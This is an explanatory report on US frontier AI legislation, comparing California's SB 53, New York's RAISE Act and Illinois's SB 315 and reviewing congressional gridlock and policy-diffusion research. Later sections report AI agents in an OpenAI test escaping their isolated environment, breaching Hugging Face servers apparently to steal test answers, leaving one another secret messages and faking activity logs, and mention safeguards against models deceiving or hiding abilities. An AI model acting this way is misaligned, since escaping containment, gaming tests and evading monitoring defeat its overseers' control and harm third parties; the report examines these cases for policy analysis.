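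Congress began working seriously on frontier AI in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies developing advanced models, and Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, began a series of nine closed forums with executives, researchers and advocates. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that left committees to draft most of the legislation. A bipartisan House task force led by Representatives Obernolte and Lieu published a report that December. Neither chamber voted on a binding safety requirement for frontier developers.

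The most important vote of 2025 concerned state laws. In May the House passed a budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it. Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Supporters of preemption tried again with the annual defence bill and failed, shortly before President Trump issued the December order against state laws. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

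Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, came closest to combining preemption with safety requirements. Three Republicans and three Democrats released the 269-page text in June 2026, days after the president had ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the safety requirements would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each would have to publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have to cover the security of unreleased model weights, the company's response to serious incidents,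 and the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Penalties could reach $1 million a day.

In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy them. A document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the federal standards. The draft itself does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them, and it would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

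Safety groups objected more to preempting state law in exchange for the duties than to the duties themselves. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the draft would turn the current minimum set by state law into a federal maximum, leaving states unable to respond to new harms. His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but opposed it because he believed a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. Supporters could reply that the draft would extend its duties to every large developer in the country, wherever it does business, and that the preemption would expire after three years. Whether that is a good trade depends on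 how much the states would otherwise have done in that time.

When Congress left to campaign in the autumn, the draft had not become law, nor had Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on evaluating AI systems or the Senate negotiators' plan to let the government block unsafe models. In November the Democrats won both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main campaign issue, but that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. Investors may have expected tighter regulation, though other factors could also have contributed to the fall.

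From January a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. The new majorities will find it easiest to investigate, because committees can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without 60 votes in the Senate or a presidential signature. Klaassen and colleagues think the election result could bring tougher oversight, closer ties to Europe and a federal standard. A statute would still have to get past a filibuster and a possible veto. A bill that only preempts state laws is now unlikely to pass, because Democratic leaders will control what reaches the floor. A bargain like Obernolte and Trahan's remains possible if Democrats can get stronger duties in return.

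The return of divided government may matter less than it seems. Different parties controlled the House and Senate in 2023–24, and Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2025–26. Congress passed no frontier AI law in either period, which fits Binder's finding that party control explains only a small part of deadlock.

### Gridlock or the ordinary delay of a new issue

Binder's published series stops in 2012, so applying the measure to AI takes some judgement. Frontier AI would almost certainly count as salient by late 2026, since the threshold is only four editorials in two years and the issue had alarmed so many voters. It may well have met the threshold in 2023–24 too.

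The result also depends on how broadly one defines the issue. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which criminalises publishing intimate images without consent, including fakes made with AI. That counts as congressional action if the issue is "AI", but not if it is the safety of frontier models, which is the relevant definition for safety requirements. Binder's generous scoring would have counted even Obernolte and Trahan's draft as a success if it had passed, regardless of how well its duties worked.

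A failure in one Congress, or even two, is not unusual. From 1947 to 2012, Congress deadlocked on about 43 percent of the issues that received the most editorials. At the 71 percent rate of 2011–12, about half of such issues would fail twice in a row even if the two failures were independent. The score counts an issue in its first year of debate the same way as one that Congress has argued over for decades, so it does not separate gridlock from the time legislators need to understand a new issue.

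The content of the disputes helps to distinguish ordinary delay from gridlock. In 2023 and 2024 members were still holding forums and writing reports, and no detailed safety bill had broad support, which looks like ordinary delay. Since then the proposed duties have become fairly concrete, and Obernolte and Trahan's resemble those that states have already enacted. But the same disagreement over state laws helped to defeat the moratorium in July 2025, kept preemption out of the defence bill that December and turned safety groups against the June 2026 draft. Congress has had a prominent issue, specific proposals and sponsors from both parties. Unless it acts before the session ends in early January, 2025–26 is a case of gridlock in Binder's sense. The case is still young compared with immigration or the tax code, which have returned to the agenda for years, but if the next Congress also fails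 to act by January 2029, the novelty of the technology will no longer be a convincing explanation.

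## How laws spread between states

By late 2026, three of the 50 states had frontier AI laws. Political scientists have studied since the 1960s why some state laws spread across the country while others stop after a few adoptions. Until 1990, most of them tested separately whether a state adopts a law because of its own politics and economy or because it follows its neighbours. These explanations are hard to judge separately because neighbouring states tend to be alike and may adopt the same law for the same domestic reasons. In *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, Berry and Berry (1990) tested both explanations in one model and brought event-history analysis into the field.

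### The yearly chance of adoption

The method divides history into state-years, one for each state in each year. Every state enters the data when the first state adopts the policy and leaves once it adopts the policy. The states still without the policy in a given year form the risk set. The model estimates the hazard rate, which is the probability that a state in the risk set will adopt the policy that year, given its own characteristics and what other states have done.

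A state with a 5 percent chance of adopting a law each year has about a 40 percent chance of adopting it within a decade, because its chance of going ten years without the law is about 60 percent (0.95 to the tenth power). If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the chance of adoption within a decade is about 65 percent.

New Hampshire started the first modern state lottery in 1964, and 27 states had one by 1986. Only 3 percent of the state-years in Berry and Berry's data contain an adoption, but the data still clearly show that states were more likely to adopt a lottery in an election year, when incomes were higher, and when more of their neighbours already had one. The estimates below are for a state with average income, finances and religious make-up.

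| Neighbours with a lottery | Chance of adoption in the year after an election | Chance of adoption in an election year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 23.4% |

Neighbouring states with lotteries raised the chance of adoption far more when politicians had their own reason to act. The model cannot show why neighbours mattered. Officials may have seen that lotteries worked, or worried that residents were crossing the border to buy tickets.

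### Four reasons to follow another government

Researchers usually distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion. In learning, officials adopt a policy because experience elsewhere persuades them that it works or wins votes. In competition, they adopt or reject a policy because of how other governments' choices will affect their own economy. In imitation, they copy a government they want to resemble, regardless of what the policy achieves. In coercion, another government, usually one at a higher level, pressures them or restricts what they can do.

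Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separated the four by studying antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. The rules covered government buildings, restaurants and young people's access to cigarettes. Each mechanism had its own measure:

| Mechanism | Measure | Odds that a city adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population under a local rule of the same kind | 49% higher for each 10 percentage points |
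| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles that lack the rule, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for a one-standard-deviation increase |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state has the rule | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state has a similar law | 26% lower |
| Coercion | Whether state law preempts local rules | 94% lower |

These figures come from separate models. When Shipan and Volden put all the mechanisms into one model, the imitation effect shrank from a factor of three to about 1.6, mainly because some of what had looked like copying a big neighbour was learning from cities across the state. They also predicted that imitation would fade quickly, since a city that copies for appearances has no reason to wait for results. As expected, the estimate for imitation fell by almost half with a two-year delay, while those for learning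 and competition fell by less than a quarter.

The measure of learning is the weakest, because it records only that officials had other cities to learn from. Shipan and Volden defend it on the grounds that antismoking rules proved effective and that cities rarely repealed them. Nobody can yet say the same of frontier AI laws, the oldest of which is little more than a year old. Legislators elsewhere can learn from California that such a law can pass, but they can't yet learn whether it makes models safer.

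The estimate for preemption is the most relevant to AI. The tobacco industry sought state laws that would block stricter city rules, much as opponents of state AI laws have sought a federal law to block them. Where the tobacco preemption laws passed, they nearly stopped new local rules. States have constitutional powers that cities lack, but a federal statute that clearly preempted state AI laws would probably have a similar effect. North Carolina, however, gave its localities three months to pass rules before its preemption law took effect, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before. A federal bill that spared existing state laws could prompt a similar rush.

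### Whether lower governments push higher ones to act

State laws might make a federal law more likely by showing that the idea works and by leading companies to ask for one national rule. They might also make it less likely, because the people who most wanted action already have it. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006) calls these the snowball effect and the pressure valve effect, and looks for both in how city antismoking rules affected state laws.

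Averaged over all 50 states, local rules had no clear effect on the chance of a state law, because they raised it in some states and lowered it in others. The direction depended on how professional the legislature was, which political scientists judge by members' pay, staff numbers and session length. In states that paid legislators nothing, the yearly chance of a statewide restaurant rule fell from 4 percent with no local rules to nearly zero once local rules covered half the population. Where legislators earned $70,000 a year, it rose from under 2 percent to more than 16 percent. At $35,000, it stayed at about 2.5 percent. The pressure valve effect, in which local rules make a state law less likely, was the stronger one in just over half the states.

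Shipan and Volden's explanation is that full-time legislators with capable staff have time to study and adapt local rules, and often hope to run for higher office on the results. Part-time legislators are more likely to treat the problem as solved. Strong health organisations also seemed to help turn local rules into state laws, but in separate analyses of the three policies, the effect was statistically significant only for restrictions on selling cigarettes outside their packs.

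Congress is better paid and better staffed than state legislatures, so this evidence suggests that state AI laws should make a federal law more likely. But the Senate, unlike the typical state legislature, needs more than a simple majority to pass a bill. Events in 2026 showed signs of state laws both helping and hindering federal legislation. Obernolte and Trahan's draft borrowed heavily from what states had already required, but safety groups were able to reject it partly because the state laws existed.

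The federal government can also influence state laws. After Congress tied federal grants to state action on youth smoking in 1992, the odds that a state would restrict the sale of loose cigarettes tripled. Congress could use grants in the same way to spread AI safety laws, though it would first have to pass a statute tying them to state action.

### Party control has overtaken geography

Lotteries and smoking rules may have spread differently from other laws. The State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database allows broader comparisons because it has adoption dates for more than 700 state policies. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) followed 602 policies from the 1950s to 2020, 549 from the database and 53 that economists have studied. For each state without a given law, they checked whether the states most similar to it had adopted the law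 more often than chance would predict. They defined similarity in several ways, including by location, demographics, presidential vote and party control of the state government.

Nearby states had about the same influence on which laws a state adopted in the 2010s as in the 1970s. Until 2000, the presidential vote was a modest predictor and party control was an inconsistent one. By the 2010s, party control was the strongest predictor for states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers.

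Their estimates imply that a state with a 5 percent yearly chance of adopting a law would have about a 7 percent chance if nearby states had adopted it much more than others, and about a 9 percent chance if states under the same party had done so. Over ten years, the increase from 5 to 9 percent a year would raise the chance of adoption from 40 percent to 61 percent.

DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the spread of a hypothetical law that California introduces in 2000. The law spreads mostly through the West when the simulation uses adoption patterns from the 1990s. With patterns from the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

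Laws spread faster than they used to. The average yearly chance of adoption rose from 3 percent in the early decades to 5 percent recently. The increase came from laws that reached 11 to 20 states within ten years, while the share that reached more than 20 did not grow. This suggests that many laws now spread quickly among the states one party controls and then stall. Democrats fully controlled California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier AI laws. That fits the pattern, but three large states are too few to establish it.

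Allied states may only be responding to the same lobbyists, so DellaVigna and Kim also looked at states that moved from divided to one-party government. Since 2000, but not before, these states have become more likely to pass laws associated with the party that took over, while their likelihood of passing bipartisan laws has not changed. This is better evidence that party control itself matters, but it does not show that officials were following other states.

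In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), Daniel Butler and colleagues tested what makes officials interested in other cities' policies. In surveys of US municipal officials, they described policies on zoning and home foreclosures and offered further information. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less interested in learning more, but their interest rose when the description emphasised the policy's success or its adoption by members of their own party. Even officials inclined to support a policy were less interested when the example came from the other party. The experiment measured interest in information rather than votes, but the results suggest that a frontier AI law in one Republican state would do more to interest other Republican legislators than several more in Democratic states.

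### Leading states and copied text

Some states may matter more than others as examples. *Persistent policy pathways*, by Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke, uses 187 policies to infer a network of leaders and followers. Its algorithm links two states when one repeatedly adopts policies after the other. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (2025), Mallinson and Jansa's review of this research, names California and New York as states that tend to set off national waves of adoption, and Florida, Texas, Oregon and Massachusetts as regional leaders.

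A state may adopt a law before others because it responds sooner to a problem they all face, so being early does not prove that it influenced them. The biggest states are also not always first. California topped DellaVigna and Kim's count of first adopters, but Connecticut also ranked near the top, while Texas and Florida were in the middle.

Copied wording is more direct evidence that legislators used another state's law. Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray compared the text of bills on the same subjects across states and found more copying in legislatures with fewer resources, especially staff. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, analysed 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions and reported that proposals often reuse and refine one another's language (ACLU and CNTR, 2026).

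Copying can produce a law that is more technically sound than its sponsors could have written alone. It can also spread a mistake, such as a badly chosen computing threshold, and amending the original does not change the copies.

### State AI bills, counted and analysed

States have passed a small share of the many AI bills they have considered. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of 181 bills from between 2018 and August 2022, of which states enacted 27. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) counted nearly 900 bills from 2019 to 2024, of which 142 passed. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, counted more than 1,000 bills in 2025, of which 219 had been signed into law by mid-September. The three counts use different definitions of an AI bill, so they give only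 a rough idea of growth.

States that voted for Donald Trump in 2024 passed 62 percent of the 219 laws. California had the most active bills but ranked twelfth for bills signed, in a count made before its governor signed SB 53. The same group notes that most AI bills are narrow or impose little regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), the private-sector AI bills that succeeded most often that year concerned healthcare, chatbots and safeguards for innovation. Such totals are therefore a poor measure of safety requirements for frontier developers.

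Parinandi and colleagues used event-history analysis to study which states adopted AI laws. States with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt them. States with larger economies and those under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to, but both results were weak. Whether a state's neighbours had acted made no detectable difference. Adoption was also less likely when inflation was high, and Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators did not want to seem preoccupied with AI while voters worried about the economy. Inflation is a less reliable predictor than unemployment because the study used the national rate, which was the same for every state in a given year. The inflation result could therefore reflect anything else that changed nationally over the few years studied.

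A study of votes on the passage of AI bills found that early votes divided the parties less than votes on other subjects did, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers, while bills to promote the industry produced no clear party divide. Frontier safety laws are closer to the consumer protection bills.

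All of this predates ChatGPT, and Parinandi called the study already dated in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*. Newer work suggests something similar about partisanship. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, traces how state AI policymaking that had looked bipartisan became polarised. Tech Policy Press' *The politics of AI innovation in the US states*, which covers 43 states in 2023 and 2024, describes Republicans as favouring light regulation and growth and Democrats as favouring earlier intervention with ethical safeguards. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* reports more failed bills in richer states, perhaps because those states introduce more bills.

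Any of these findings could change as more states act. Mallinson and Jansa reran the same analysis on 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, adding one year of adoptions at a time. The estimated influence of neighbouring states swung widely until about 20 states had adopted a policy, and its statistical significance sometimes kept changing after that. Berry and Berry's lottery result held when the data were extended to 2013, although the effect shrank. Mallinson and Jansa mention studies of AI policy as examples of early snapshots, which may describe only the kind of state that acts first.

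### When one or two states may be enough

The large datasets are better for predicting which states will act than for judging what their laws achieve. The policy database records the year each state adopted a policy, but not the policy's text, how strictly the state enforced it, or whether the state later repealed it. Many of its entries are also unlike AI safety laws, including 187 model laws from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts nonpartisan legislation for states, and about 100 policies that mostly concern professional licences. Among the policies that economists had studied, DellaVigna and Kim could classify some as effective or ineffective, and they found that party politics had come to play a larger part in the spread of both.

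Frontier AI laws also differ from the policies in these studies in that they may not need to spread to have a national effect. A smoking rule protects people only in the place that adopts it. But a frontier developer usually trains one model for customers everywhere, so one or two large states could set a national minimum for disclosure and testing even if no other state copied them. This is less true of limits on release, because a company could withhold a model from one state and sell it in the others.

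Competition between states should restrain AI safety laws less than it restrained smoking rules. Smokers could drive to a restaurant in the next town, but a developer that still does business in California cannot escape the state's law by moving its offices. States may still fear losing data centres or offices to places seen as friendlier to the industry.

Adoption by more states would mainly affect how durable the rules are. If California repealed its law, New York's and Illinois's would remain. Members of Congress from every adopting state would also have a local law to defend against federal preemption. But laws with different terms would strengthen the companies' argument for a single federal rule. Closely copied laws would avoid that problem, but they would share legal weaknesses, so a Supreme Court ruling against one could undo the others.

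## The California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws compared

The frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois read like versions of California's SB 53. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to register from January 2027 but doesn't require them to publish a safety framework or hire an independent auditor until January 2028.

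### What each law requires

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

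Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that ignores these duties faces no fine under them. This gap may matter more as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

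| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Same wording as California |
| Public report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Same as New York |
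| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the most serious risks, with special rules that help them in court | None in the act | For the same staff, without the special court rules |
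| Registration and fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
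| Changing who is covered | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides | New office recommends, legislature decides | Emergency Management Agency recommends, legislature decides |
| General power to write rules | No | Yes | No |

The most important difference for technical competence is New York's rulemaking power, which lets its new office add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. California's emergency office can write rules only to recognise equivalent federal reporting requirements, and Illinois's agency has a similarly narrow role.

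Under California's whistleblower section, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the section covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this narrow eligibility to late amendments. Illinois copied the narrow definition but left out the rules on proof.

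### How the text reached three states

SB 53 began as a compromise after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. According to Mission Local, SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and maintain a way to shut down their models. OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical".

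After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that others can check. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was meant to apply it. One version required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, with a delay to let the auditing industry grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators then dropped the audits, so the final version still largely trusted companies but lost much of the verification. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

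New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a bill covering models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending act, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaces the whole article with one that follows California's law almost line by line. Some of the legislative findings are also the same, including that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's law differs from California's in its 72-hour deadline, registration system, fees, new office with rulemaking power and higher penalties for repeat violations.

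Illinois legislators borrowed just as openly. One bill, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, took the title of California's law and renamed its planned public computing cluster from CalCompute to ILCompute. Another Illinois bill opens with a finding from SB 53, replacing "Californians" with "Illinoisans" and wildfire prevention with education. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, combines California's framework and whistleblower sections with New York's deadline, registration system and penalties. Its main addition is an audit requirement, which had precedents in SB 1047, in the earlier version of SB 53 and in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate Illinois bill from the same session.

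Learning, one of the mechanisms researchers use to explain how laws spread, fits this sequence poorly, at least if it means learning what a law achieves. Hochul and New York's legislators agreed to adopt most of California's text before SB 53 had taken effect. Illinois enacted its law when SB 53 was six months old and California had not published any official results. The copied findings look like imitation, but imitation doesn't explain why New York gave up a bill its legislature had passed. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

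Negotiation therefore best explains New York's law. The same few companies operate in every state, and California's text was a settlement they had already begun preparing to follow. It also had some industry support. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, describe Anthropic as an early supporter of SB 53, although the company said it would prefer a consistent federal approach. Negotiation explains Illinois's law less well, because legislators there restored the audits that California's had dropped. They had probably learned from New York and California which terms could pass, and used the common text as a base for a stricter law.

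### Duties that set a standard

Officials can check compliance with some of the duties without judging how safe a model is. For example, they can check whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours. The public report on a new model must include, among other things, the model's release date, its intended uses, the results of the developer's risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The ban on misleading statements about risk also sets a standard, but it is harder to apply because it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

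The laws mostly let developers set the standards in their own frameworks. The ten subjects that a framework must address include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. The laws do not specify how low the thresholds must be or how strong the safeguards must be. A developer could also meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it consults them whenever it sees a need. But once a developer publishes its framework, it must follow the framework or risk a penalty.

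This arrangement has a technical advantage because a developer can revise its framework as soon as its models change, and it must review the framework at least once a year. But the developer also writes the standard and benefits if it is weak. A developer can only break promises it has made, so the laws give it a reason to make fewer or vaguer ones. In July 2026 KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates leading AI companies, had warned that many of them were quietly retreating from safety commitments. Competition alone could explain the retreat, but nothing in SB 53 prevents it.

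New York's requirement that developers describe their practices "in detail" might discourage vague documents, because the attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer fails to publish a compliant one. It will be unclear how much detail is enough until the new office writes rules or a court decides a case.

Illinois's audits check whether developers keep their promises. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, no financial interest in the developer, and access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and it may remove trade secrets and security details from the copy it sends to the state. The audit tests compliance with the law's framework and disclosure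 section, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework would pass.

### What an official could enforce from OpenAI's framework

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework requires such models to have protections against misaligned behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The Midas Project said these protections did not appear to have been in place before release.

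OpenAI disputed this reading, arguing that the protections were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The dispute was therefore about what OpenAI had meant by its wording and about a test of independence that OpenAI had chosen.

SB 53 would let California's attorney general take such a case to court, where a judge would have to interpret the framework. A clear promise would be fairly easy to enforce, since the penalty for breaking a framework has no good-faith exception, but an ambiguous promise gives the company a defence. The attorney general could not argue that OpenAI should have promised more.

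| What an official might want | Could SB 53 compel it? |
|---|---|
| Publication of the framework and a summary of each new model's risk assessments | Yes |
| Safeguards that the framework clearly promises | Yes, through a penalty for not providing them |
| Safeguards that the framework promises ambiguously | Only if a court accepts the official's reading |
| A correction to a misleading claim of compliance | Partly, through a penalty, unless the claim was reasonable and in good faith |
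| A lower threshold for treating a model as dangerous | No |
| Continued use of a safeguard that OpenAI has removed from its framework | No, but OpenAI must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| A delay in releasing a dangerous model | Only if the framework itself promises one |

A later OpenAI model shows how much depends on the developer's own thresholds. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra had reached what the company considers a critical level of risk, at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. If its framework required that pause, the attorney general could have penalised the company for continuing the work. But the same model might not have triggered any requirement if OpenAI had set the critical level higher.

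### The incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents found a way out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, ten days after Illinois became the third state to adopt California's definition of a reportable incident.

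Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the attack with that definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, such as a death, a bodily injury or catastrophic damage. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if somebody is hurt as a result.

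The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was meant to measure hacking skills rather than deception, so any deception arguably occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to establish, because the attack had caused little financial harm and no injuries.

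California's officials reached a similar conclusion. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Those findings make deception much easier to show, although the dispute over catastrophic risk remains. They also show a flaw in the reporting duty. A developer may need a full investigation to learn whether an incident qualifies, but the report is meant to tell officials that an investigation is necessary.

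The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 is not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That limit is reasonable if reports are burdensome or officials could not handle many of them, but SB 53 requires little more than the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. Arnold and Llerena argue that a requirement this light could apply to far more incidents, including model theft and loss of control that hurt nobody. They would keep the narrow definition for more demanding reports.

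Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of risks from internal use, but the laws set no minimum for how thorough an assessment must be, so a company that looks less closely has less to report. The California and Illinois laws expressly allow officials to share incident reports with the federal government but have no such provision for the internal-use summaries. New York's law lets its office share both. Sharing the summaries could help if one revealed a threat to national security, which a state agency could do little about alone.

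### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

Of the three laws, only SB 53 was in force during 2026, and little is public about what developers did to comply with it. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The major developers had published frameworks voluntarily before the law existed, as stated in SB 53's findings, so having a framework is weak evidence that the law changed anything. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

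From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the state's attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. These summaries are the first official information due under the three laws, but they will be anonymized and aggregated, which will make it hard to judge any one company. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York's first yearly report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

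The incident summaries may be short. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), SB 53 did not require reports of the Hugging Face attack or of other cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed during the summer. California has alleged that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Many of these may have been minor, but the difference suggests that a company can leave much undisclosed under the present rules.

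No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. California's most important AI safety case so far, its November lawsuit against OpenAI, does not rest on SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older unfair competition and public nuisance laws. This does not prove that SB 53 is unenforceable, since prosecutors choose the claims they think they can win.

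The attack led to demands for a stronger law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An order can direct agencies to use their existing powers, but the legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change its definition of an incident.

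### Arguments over the laws

Companies and their lawyers object most often to the number of separate state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes three states using "the same core regulatory template". The second description fits the laws better. Their differences mostly add duties and seldom conflict, so a developer that meets the 72-hour deadline, writes a detailed framework and passes the Illinois audit will have met most of California's requirements. It would still have to register twice, pay two sets of fees and deal with three state offices, which is a modest burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

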